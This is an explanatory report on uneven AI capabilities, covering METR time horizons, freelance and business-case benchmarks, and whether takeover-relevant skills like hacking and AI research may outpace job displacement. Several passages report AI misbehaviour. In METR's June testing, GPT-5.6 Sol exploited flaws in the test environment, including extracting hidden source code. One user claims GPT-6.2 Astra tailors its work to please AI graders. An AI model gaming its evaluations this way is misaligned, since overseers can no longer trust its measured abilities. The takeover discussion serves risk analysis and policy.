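# AI's early strength in coding, AI research and cyber offense, and whether it puts takeover skills ahead of job displacement

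## What does it mean for AI to be ahead at some kinds of work, and why does the order matter?

AI systems are much better at some kinds of work than at others, and the pattern does not match what people find hard. Mathematics and ordinary prose showed the gap in late 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had worked out with Anthropic's AI model, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step, and two organisations that develop Lean and its mathematics library certified it a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge chose the direction. Claude then made technical advances beyond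 his command of some of the mathematics, by his own account in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Models of the same generation write long prose badly. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who studies AI at work, wrote in his newsletter, One Useful Thing (2026), that AI is "still quite a bad long-form writer", even though its mathematics went from terrible to superhuman over the same 30 months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196* (2026), a weekly survey of AI news, called AIs "remarkably bad" at writing just after the Riemann proof came out. These are the judgements of two heavy users, and nobody has measured the deficit as rigorously as a proof checker such as Lean checks mathematics.

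### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models available at a given date, so the models that qualify change over time. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the field for about a year from early 2023. By Mollick's count, 180 models now beat GPT-4 as it was at release, and 19 of them run on a modern smartphone. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, to take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. In 2024 Mollick would have made a chart by going back and forth with a chatbot. For his 2026 post he gave an agent a couple of sentences, and it did the research, graphing and layout in minutes.

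A benchmark is a collection of test items with a rule for scoring them. Benchmarks are inexpensive to run and allow comparison, but a high score can mislead. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, a sceptical essay on language models, gives two examples. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones, which strongly suggests that the earlier problems were in its training data. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems (five of the kiwis were a bit smaller than average), and every model they tested did substantially worse. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so the examples are now less relevant than the concern that high scores can mislead.

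Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI is useful for measuring how fast models improve overall, but it cannot show a model's capability profile, meaning how strong the model is at each kind of work compared with people. Two models with the same ECI may be good at quite different things.

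Tasks also differ in how easy they are to specify and check. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that people can verify, often automatically. Proving a theorem in Lean is about as well-specified as a task can be. A messy task has unclear goals, missing context, other people involved or no quick way to check success. Mollick's *The Shape of AI*, in One Useful Thing, gives examples from consulting and design: getting the many parties involved to agree, or understanding the unwritten rules that determine what people need. Most jobs include both kinds of task.

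### The jagged frontier

People usually call an uneven capability profile "jagged", a term that comes from a 2023 experiment with management consultants. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues (2026) worked with Boston Consulting Group to test 758 of its consultants. The working paper came out in September 2023, and *Organization Science* published it in March 2026.

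Each consultant first did a task without AI, to set a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus a short course on how to prompt it. About half of the consultants invented and marketed a shoe for a niche market, a job split into 18 tasks that the team had pretested to make sure GPT-4 could help. Consultants with AI finished 12.2% more of these tasks and worked 25.1% faster. Human graders gave the control group an average of 4.4 out of 10 and the AI users 1.3 to 1.5 points more.

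The other half got a business case that looked about as hard, and here the team had deliberately set a trap. The spreadsheet pointed one way, and remarks in the interview notes pointed another. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants found the right answer. With GPT-4 the figure was 70.6%, and with GPT-4 and the prompting course it was 60%, as the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) recounts. GPT-4 processed the numbers correctly and missed the clue in the interviews, and the consultants followed it. (The "19% less likely" in the paper's abstract is a drop of 19 percentage points. In relative terms it is about 23%.)

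Dell'Acqua and colleagues concluded from their experiment that AI has a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that it can improve people's work on one task and worsen it on another that seems equally difficult to a person. The experiment shows convincingly that such a frontier existed in 2023. It cannot show how much of a consultant's work lay beyond the frontier, because the researchers chose tasks to fall on either side of it.

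The phrase has since changed its meaning. In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, posted about "jagged intelligence", by which he meant that models could solve complex mathematical problems yet get wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger. Mollick replied with a link to the consulting paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it. O'Toole (2026) reproduces the exchange in *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. Karpathy's sense, which compares the model alone with people, is the one that caught on, whereas Dell'Acqua's frontier described people working with a model.

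By 2026 the term "jagged" was in wide use. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a formal economic treatment, starts from the observation that a system can be very good on average and still hard to use productively, because people can't tell where its weaknesses are. Metz (2026), in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, introduced the term to newspaper readers with the story of a Sri Lankan engineer who told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, asked whether to walk or drive, and was told to walk. In November OpenAI used "the jagged frontier" in the title of *Research acceleration* (2026), its report on how coding agents speed up its own research and where they remain uneven.

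People disagree about what the jaggedness means. The Yale Review's essayist thinks such bizarre errors show that any internal picture of the world these systems have is unlike ours. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, Karpathy attributes at least some of the complaints to people using different models. He thinks many people formed their opinion on free or outdated versions, while others use the latest models with good tools, so the two groups talk past each other. That probably explains many of the silly mistakes people report, but it does not explain the weak prose, since Mollick was using one of the newest models when he complained of it.

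### Displacement, takeover and their order

Economy-wide displacement means that AI does most paid work across occupations, so that employers no longer need most people's labour. This requires much more than AI being able to do most of the tasks in most jobs. In Mollick's best example, a team using GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated twelve Cochrane reviews (systematic summaries of the medical evidence on a question) in two days. The researchers estimated that the same work would take people about twelve work-years, and the model was more accurate than the human reviewers. But it could not open supplementary files or email authors to ask for unpublished data. Those gaps accounted for under 1% of the errors, but they were enough to keep an expert in the process.

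Other obstacles don't depend on how capable the AI is. Even if a model finds promising drugs ten times faster, the drugs still have to go through clinical trials, which are slow because patients take time to recruit and monitor. For reasons like these, AI can be capable of doing a job years before it replaces the people who do it.

Job loss can also catch up suddenly. Mollick uses the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for the one weak component that holds back a whole system. When AI companies fix such a component, everything it was holding back advances at once. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, offers the related hypothesis that highly jagged systems may mostly complement workers, who keep an advantage wherever the model is weak. Smoother systems might have little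 effect on jobs until they become cheaper than people for the same quality, and then substitution could be rapid and wholesale. The paper presents no labour-market data for this, so it remains a conjecture, but it is a reason to doubt that job loss must be gradual.

Takeover means that an AI system, or several acting together, gains lasting control over society against people's will. Takeover-relevant skills are the abilities that takeover scenarios depend on, including hacking, AI research, persuasion and strategic planning. Hacking and AI research rely heavily on writing software, which is what models do best. This raises the question of whether AI systems will acquire the skills to seize power before or after they can replace people across the economy.

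If AI systems gain takeover skills before they displace many workers, wages and unemployment could still look roughly normal. A government that treats mass job loss as its signal to act would then see no reason to act. It would need to watch other signals instead, such as tests of what models can do, security incidents, and how much of AI research is done by AI systems. Morris and colleagues describe a small version of the danger, in which an unpredicted jump in automated discovery of software flaws could compromise power grids or banks before their defences mature. They want regulators to track which abilities are growing fastest so that there is time to prepare.

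If job displacement comes first, the harm is slower and easier to see. Workers whom employers do not need cannot strike effectively, and a state that gets its revenue from machines depends less on its citizens' consent. That loss of leverage would show up in wages, employment figures and elections while people still held most of the formal power. The public would have reason and time to demand a response, though it might not get a good one. And any AI system that later tried to take control would already be running much of the economy.

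The DeepMind researchers say that a very jagged system, one much better at some tasks than others, may need people to bridge its gaps. That would make it less likely to escape control than a system with more even abilities, since planning a biological attack or carrying out a complex hack rarely depends on one narrow skill. But they also expect that very strong abilities in a few areas could transform society long before AI reaches a good general level, and that such strengths in coding and AI research might be an early sign of systems improving themselves. A lead in coding therefore doesn't by itself show whether takeover skills will come before job displacement. That also depends on whether a takeover needs only a few strong abilities, which would suggest it comes early, or broad competence, which would suggest it comes at about the same time as displacement.

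### Level and speed

How long a gap between the two could last depends on the sense in which AI is ahead. "AI is ahead in coding" can mean that models are better at coding than at other work today, or that they are improving faster at it. Either can be true without the other, but discussions of jaggedness often blur them.

In a made-up example, coding agents can handle tasks eight times as long as office agents can, and both lengths double every four months. Eight is three doublings, so office agents reach any given task length twelve months after coding agents, for as long as the trend holds. If the length for office agents instead doubles every eight months, they take 24 months to reach the length coding agents handle today, and they reach next year's coding length 36 months after coding agents do. The lag grows by a month every month. In the first case, society has a year between the arrival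 of whatever coding skill makes possible and AI becoming equally strong at office work. In the second, AI could become overwhelmingly strong at hacking while people continue to do most office work for a long time.

Real data can go a third way, with the weaker skill improving faster. Morris and colleagues propose to measure jaggedness by putting each of a model's scores on a human scale:

z = (x − μ) / σ

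Here x is the model's score on a task, μ is the human average and σ is the standard deviation among people. z is capped, for example at 3 in either direction, so that one extreme result cannot outweigh the rest. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of a model's z-scores across all the tasks. A model with the same z-score on every task has J = 0, whether that score is high or low.

Their worked example compares two Google models on two benchmarks, AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles).

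| Model | z, mathematics | z, visual puzzles | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

The newer model is still at a higher level in mathematics than in visual puzzles, but it gained 1.49 in visual puzzles and only 0.30 in mathematics, so its profile became smoother. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, had the same impression, telling Metz in April 2026 that "the valleys in the technology are closing." Some valleys have hardly moved, though. Mollick names long-form writing and memory, the ability to learn something new on the job and keep it.

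The Gemini figures should not carry much weight. They were meant only to illustrate the method, and two benchmarks are too few to make a profile. The mathematics score also shows a problem with comparing speeds of improvement, because a test with little room left at the top makes the strongest skills look as though they have slowed down. AIME has fifteen questions, and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 14.25. A perfect paper would have earned a z-score of 2.50, so the mathematics score could barely rise on that test, however much better the model became. The cap at 3 has a similar effect, since a model ten standard deviations above the experts would get the same score as one three above.

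## Do models improve faster at software and mathematics than at other work?

Scores on a fixed test stop showing progress once they near the maximum, as happened with AIME. Task length can show progress for longer because people can keep setting longer tasks, which is one reason the most cited measure of AI progress uses it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced this measure, the time horizon, in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

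### How the time horizon works

METR starts by timing people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, it pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of its tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. An agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from the task's length. In simplified form the curve is:

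success odds = exp(β · log2(h / t))

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so odds of 1 mean a 50% success rate. The length of the task is t, the model's time horizon is h, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the odds are 1. Each doubling of t divides the odds by exp(β).

Suppose a model has a horizon of 100 minutes and a β of 0.6, which is about the average on METR's tasks. A 25-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the odds of success are exp(0.6 × 2), or 3.3 to 1, and the model succeeds about 77% of the time. A 400-minute task is two doublings longer, and the success rate is about 23%. An 80% success rate requires odds of 4 to 1, so the task must be ln(4) / 0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than the horizon, or about 20 minutes. The model's horizon is therefore 100 minutes for a user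 who can accept failure half the time, but about 20 minutes for a user who can accept it one time in five.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can reliably complete some of them and reliably fail others. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. The people METR times are new to each task, as a new contractor would be, so someone who already knew the project would be quicker.

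The estimates are rough. In January 2026, one of the method's main authors, writing for METR, gave the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Errors of this size barely affect the long-run trend, because horizons have grown from seconds to hours since 2019, but they make a 10% or 20% gap between two models meaningless.

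### METR's comparison across domains in 2025

Almost all of METR's tasks were about software or research, so a rising horizon couldn't show whether models were improving faster there than elsewhere. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, used nine existing benchmarks to find out. For most of these, the only public data was a single percentage per model. One number can't determine both the horizon h and β, so METR assumed a β of 0.6 and solved for the h that would produce the observed score.

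The best models had time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in each of software, competition mathematics and science questions, and those horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by sight, clicking through websites and desktop programs as a person would, were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model that could do 100 minutes of software work could do only one to two and a half minutes of computer use. But the computer-use horizons were growing about as fast.

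A 50-fold gap is log2(50), or about 5.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, that is a constant delay of roughly 23 months, so METR put computer use about two years behind software. On this evidence, software was far ahead of computer use but was not improving faster.

Self-driving improved more slowly. METR used crowd-sourced records of how far Tesla cars travelled before the driver had to take over, and counted an hour without intervention as success at an hour-long task. Tesla's horizon doubled about every 20 months. A horizon that doubles every four months grows 32-fold in that time, so the ratio between the two grows 16-fold. METR added that Waymo, which doesn't publish comparable data, was probably far ahead of Tesla, so the slow rate may be specific to Tesla.

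The human times behind these figures are less reliable than those in METR's own suite. For OSWorld, the benchmark of desktop tasks, METR used the length of the demonstrations and corrected for how often people failed. For one mathematics benchmark, a METR researcher timed himself on 28 problems. METR also warned that OSWorld was nearly its only evidence on domains with short horizons, too little to tell whether such domains usually catch up or stagnate.

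In some domains the measure doesn't work. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Accuracy fell so slowly with length that METR would have had to extrapolate to videos of over 1,000 minutes to find the length at which the model would get half the questions right. METR therefore left out any benchmark on which most models had a β below 0.25, where β measures how strongly success depends on length.

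### Software and mathematics by late 2026

By May 2026 the software horizon had become too long for METR's tasks to measure reliably. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart that month, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite. If a model succeeds at nearly every task, the results give little data on where it would start to fail. METR (2026) had already enlarged the suite in January and re-estimated 14 models, and the new estimates mostly stayed within the earlier error bars.

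Long tasks are expensive to build, and when METR published the January note, it had only estimated, not measured, how long most of its longest tasks take humans. If those estimates are systematically off, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

Cheating can also make the horizon a less reliable measure of ability. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with its standard setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such attempts.

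*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next update, published on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take an expert about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete still doubles about every 3.6 months. This account is second-hand, but it is roughly what the earlier trend would predict. Going from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes to 40 hours takes just over four doublings, and Astra was released about 13 months after GPT-5. The comparison can't be exact because the task suites differ.

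Models improved even more at mathematics. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level, aimed at research mathematicians. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected version with 43 problems after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Astra scored 97.6% on this version in September and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores are for different versions, but the corrections could not plausibly explain a rise from 5% to nearly 100%.

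SWE-bench Verified, long the standard coding test, asks a model to fix real faults in open-source projects and then runs automated tests on the fix. OpenAI concluded in a February 2026 audit that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well, The Decoder reported. Frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Because prior exposure inflates scores and faulty tests lower them, it is unclear how much of the benchmark's recent rise or plateau reflects ability. Epoch rated it "Flawed" in September.

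In 2026, METR still used its 2025 comparison as its reference for computer use and driving, in the January note and on its results page. If computer-use agents stayed two years behind software agents, they would reach the 100-minute horizon that software agents had in early 2025 at about the start of 2027. At its old rate, Tesla's driving horizon would have doubled less than once since the comparison. These are projections from noisy data, and the lag should be measured again before anyone relies on it being constant.

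### Broad gains on written work

Two studies of open-ended written work are evidence against a special lead for software. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech, experienced workers judged AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. The study examined whether automation comes as crashing waves, in which a narrow set of tasks goes quickly from nearly impossible to nearly solved, or as a rising tide, in which performance improves gradually on tasks of all lengths.

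The study began with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks workers do in each occupation. GPT-4 picked out 11,768 of 18,786 tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 turned these into short scenarios that included all the necessary information, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them in at most 700 words. Workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that an AI had written them. A 7 meant that the answer was of minimally sufficient quality and a manager could use it without edits. The July 2026 version of the study covers 6,648 tasks and more than 60,000 ratings.

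Models scored at least 7 on 60% of the task instances. That share was only about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks ten times as long. On METR's curve, with a β of 0.6, a model that succeeds 60% of the time would succeed about 17% of the time at a task ten times as long. Between mid-2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models went from 60% to over 70% on tasks of about an hour and a half, and newer models gained about as much on long tasks as on short ones.

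Software had no visible lead in this data. Computer and mathematical occupations had a success rate of 55.6%, below office support at 63.9% and installation, maintenance and repair at 69.0%. Legal work was lowest, at 49.8%. With a few exceptions, newer models also improved by similar amounts across occupational groups.

*BusinessCaseBench* is a second test of open-ended work, based on business school case studies. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, took 615 questions from 238 cases in eighteen disciplines and turned each instructor's solution into a checklist. One question is whether a hospital should promote a brilliant doctor who doesn't fit its collaborative culture. Another model marked the answers against the checklists, and three human annotators checked the method on a sample without seeing the automatic scores.

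The team ran four OpenAI models, released over about two years, on the same questions. With partial credit, the average score rose from 63.9% for GPT-4 Turbo to 87.2% for GPT-5.4. The share of questions on which a model met every checklist item rose from 13.2% to 47.6%. On that strict measure, scores improved by 36.2 points on questions without numbers and by 30.4 points on numerical ones, the opposite of what one would expect if progress were mainly about calculation. GPT-5.4 scored only 1.1 points higher than GPT-5 on the strict measure, even though there was plenty of room to improve.

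A late addition to the study suggests that gains in coding don't automatically carry over to other work. Anthropic emphasized software engineering when it marketed Claude Fable 5, a much larger model than its predecessors. On the business cases, Fable 5 scored 88.0% with partial credit, against 88.4% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the strict measure it was 1.3 points ahead, well within the margin of error. This is a single comparison between two models from one company, and Patel and colleagues call their conclusion provisional.

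### Comparing the speeds

Both studies show fast improvement outside software, but how it compares with software depends on the unit. Mertens and colleagues calculate that a model's time horizon, the length of job task it can do at a given success rate, doubles every 2.7 months, compared with METR's four months for software. Their figure is so short because success rates in their data fall only slightly as tasks get longer. The slope of their curve is 0.27 per tenfold increase in task length, or about 0.08 per doubling, against METR's 0.6. At that slope, two extra percentage points of success are enough to double the horizon, so a doubling doesn't mean much. The 0.08 is also far below 0.25, the slope at which METR stops using horizons. Mertens and colleagues prefer to track the success rate, and in those terms the failure rate takes 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve.

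The odds of success on a task of fixed length are a fairer unit. In METR's formula, each doubling of h multiplies those odds by exp(β). With a β of 0.6 and three doublings a year, the odds grow by a factor of exp(1.8), or about six, each year. The table shows the same arithmetic for the other data, using the rise from 13.2% to 47.6% directly for the business cases.

| Tasks | Data from | Yearly growth in the odds of success |
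|---|---|---|
| Software and research, β = 0.6 | METR | about 6 times |
| The same, with a slope refitted by the MIT team | Mertens and colleagues | about 2.7 times |
| Business cases, every checklist item met | Patel and colleagues | about 2.4 times |
| Written job tasks, rated 7 or higher | Mertens and colleagues | about 1.4 times |

Software improves fastest by this calculation, but the size of its lead is uncertain. The MIT team refit METR's data and got a slope about half as steep as METR's, which alone reduces the growth in odds from 6 to 2.7, barely above the business cases. Human ratings also understate progress. If raters sometimes reject a good answer for idiosyncratic reasons, no model can get close to 100%, and the odds stop growing while the model is still improving.

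### Do low pass marks or text-only tasks explain the disagreement?

The MIT success rates look so high because the pass mark is low. Requiring the quality of an average worker reduces the success rate from 60% to 49.7%, and requiring better than average reduces it to 27%. Because the curves are so flat, a higher standard also shortens the horizons greatly. The curves fitted to all 41 models put the 50% horizon at about 100 hours for minimally sufficient work and about 2.6 hours for average work. In an earlier version of the paper, from spring 2026, Mertens and colleagues reported a fall from about three hours to nine minutes for the best models of mid-2024. Any claim that AI can do day-long office tasks should therefore include the standard of quality required.

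However, success barely depends on task length at any pass mark, so the pass mark doesn't explain the flat curve. The slope is 0.27 at the lowest mark, 0.26 at the middle one and 0.21 at the highest. The gains also remain under a stricter mark. On the MIT tasks, the odds of success multiply by about 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 each year at the three marks, and on the business cases the strict measure rose by more points than the lenient one.

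The text-only format probably hides much of the software lead. A programmer given a 20-hour task, the average in the computer and mathematical group, would open files, write code, run it and fix it. In the MIT study, a model had 700 words and no tools, and a worker judged the result by reading it. The format helps models in the trades, where they can give a good answer about repairing a machine without repairing it. Task length can't account for the ranking, since on the study's own slope it explains only about 4 of the 13 points between computer work and repair work. The study also covers models only up to August 2025, before most of the growth in software horizons described above.

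But a text-only format alone doesn't make progress slow or curves flat. METR's data on one set of competition mathematics problems excluded models that used code or other tools, and those problems were still in the fast group. Competitive programming, where the answer is also text, had an even steeper curve than METR's own tasks. Both kinds of problem have answers that are either right or wrong. Mertens and colleagues think the most important difference between their tasks and METR's is of this kind, because METR's are relatively deterministic and theirs often have many acceptable answers.

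The team tested some rival explanations. Leaving METR's shortest tasks out of the refit changed its slope only slightly, from 1.08 to 0.99 per tenfold increase. Errors in the workers' time estimates would also flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference, which the team considers implausible. An error that large seems less implausible for the longest tasks. One example rated as a week's work asks for the design of a nine-month leadership programme at a manufacturer with 1,200 employees. A 700-word reply to that is an outline, and a rater might well accept it as one. If so, the measured task is much shorter than the one the worker estimated at a week.

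Mertens told Murray in *How will AI automation hit* that the success rates don't show what share of tasks firms can or should automate today. His team projects that by 2030 models will succeed at 88% to 97% of these tasks at the minimal standard, but treats this as an upper bound because the projection assumes that recent progress continues.

### Where answers can be checked

Both sides of this comparison use tasks selected in ways that favour AI. METR expects benchmarks to be easier for models than real work in the same field, because benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score. Cheap scoring also makes tasks useful for training, because developers can automatically reward correct answers. METR's January note points out that benchmark builders who want to avoid overestimating real-world ability therefore have to make more realistic exercises than AI companies do. Benchmark builders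 also tend to choose tasks that models can't do yet but might within a year or two, which biases the record towards fields where progress is about to happen.

METR has some direct evidence of the size of the gap. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks in the original study, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole rather than by automatic tests. Faisal reports a similar result from the November update, in which no model met the standard on work that depends on judgement.

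Ramez Naam, a technology author and critic of fast AI forecasts, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that mechanical scoring favors cut-and-dried tasks even within computer science. He cites OpenAI's data on its own researchers' work, where the time horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This supports a gap in how fast models improve as well as in how well they perform, though the data cover only four months at one company.

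The two studies of written work also have omissions. The MIT team dropped tasks for which GPT-4 rated a language model as of little use, and its scenarios leave out work that involves opening files or going back and forth with other people. The business-case checklists don't penalise false claims about anything not on the list. METR noted in 2025 that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that the benchmarks it compared barely covered the key skills of either. It also expected the date of full automation to depend on how fast the last skills improve, and those skills have the least data.

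## How well does AI do whole office and creative jobs?

Clients who hire a designer or an analyst want finished work, often several files that must be consistent. The tests described so far mostly consist of single tasks, and many are scored by a program. Since late 2025, several groups have tested AI agents on whole jobs, and the more careful groups have had people judge the results. Agents succeed at a much smaller share of these jobs than of coding tasks, but on some of the tests their success rate is rising at least as fast.

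### Real freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from freelance projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, started with the categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They recruited 358 freelancers, bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each, and narrowed 550 candidate projects to 240 in 23 categories, including architecture, product design and data analysis.

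Each project has a client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. In one, the client wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company and supplied only a recorded voiceover. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Some much larger projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

The RLI leaves out physical work, projects that involve talking to the client, and work whose value shows only later, such as improving a website's search ranking. It also leaves out back-end programming, which builds the parts of software that users never see, because evaluators can't easily inspect it in a web browser. Dropping client contact probably makes the RLI easier for AI than real freelancing, and dropping back-end programming makes it harder.

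Evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and give it one of three marks. A 1 means a reasonable client would reject it, a 2 means it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work, and a 3 means it is better. The automation rate is the share of projects marked 2 or 3. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could meet every item and still fall short of a professional standard.

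Three people judge each project and the majority decides. Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, reports a 94.4% agreement rate among them. That is close to what chance would produce, because early agents failed at least 97% of projects, and two raters who each rejected 97% at random would agree 94% of the time.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. No earlier agent had exceeded 4.2%.

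Many reports give Fable 5's score as 16.1%, the figure the center first published. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had covered only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%. The current score of 15.8% is based on 38 successes out of 240 projects, up from 35 successes in the original figure.

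The rates are uncertain because there were so few successes. Scale Labs doesn't report a confidence interval, but a standard calculation gives a range of 12% to 21% for Fable 5 and about 1% to 5% for the 2.5% rate from October. The rise is much too large to be due to chance.

Some of the improvement comes from a better set-up. The original agents could spend up to $30 on each project. The 2026 limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, because Anthropic charges more per unit of text for that model. The 2026 agents also had up to 24 hours per project, a powerful graphics processor where they needed one, and a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this loop improved the results, but it has not yet published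 how much the extra spending contributed.

If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, more than the average professional charged. That is an upper limit, since most projects finished under the cap, but it leaves out the cost of reviewing the 84% of results that a client would reject.

### What goes wrong, and why AI judges miss it

Scale Labs sorted the early agents' failures by type, with some projects failing in more than one way. The work was amateurish in 45.6% of failures, incomplete in 35.7% (such as a video that stopped too soon), and inconsistent across files in 14.8% (such as a house that changed shape between two views). The successes were mostly in separating vocals from music, making logos and advertising images, writing reports and collecting data.

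Newer models make less crude mistakes. One client wanted a 3D model and renders of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but up close the prongs holding the stone were rounded and carelessly made. The center published three of Fable 5's deliverables as examples and judged that a client would not accept any of them as finished work.

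Another client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice this.

Examples like this make it hard to replace human evaluators with AI. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened both deliverables and decided whether a client would accept the agent's work. The team adjusted one threshold until the judge accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier agents, as human evaluators had. It then tested the judge on work from two models that had not been used to tune it.

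| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, but overestimated their success rates by factors of 2.9 and 2.3. According to the center, judging a project takes the same skill with professional software that agents lack when doing one. Newer models may also be learning to produce work that AI judges rate highly. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is good at producing work that an AI grader will score highly, which may not be what the user wanted. That is one heavy user's impression, but it would explain why a judge that was accurate on old models overestimated new ones so much.

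### Long projects are not harder for AI

Longer projects on the RLI aren't harder for AI, contrary to the assumption behind METR's time horizon. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they took a professional, each model's success rate was flat or rose slightly with length. Agents can't reliably transcribe a piece of music or playtest a fast video game, which a skilled person does quickly, but in a few minutes they can finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours.

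The flat curve in the MIT study might have come from its text-only format, but RLI agents had real files and software, and their success rate still didn't decline on longer tasks. If length mattered as much here as it does on METR's software tasks, the effect would probably show up in 38 successes. Length seems to predict difficulty well in software but poorly across freelance work as a whole, so it doesn't make sense to state how many hours of design work AI can do.

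### Office work at one employer

In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho gave AI a set of his own tasks, and it failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger version of this test, the Epoch Automation Reports. It uses tasks that Epoch's employees do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and AI's work is held to the same standards as theirs.

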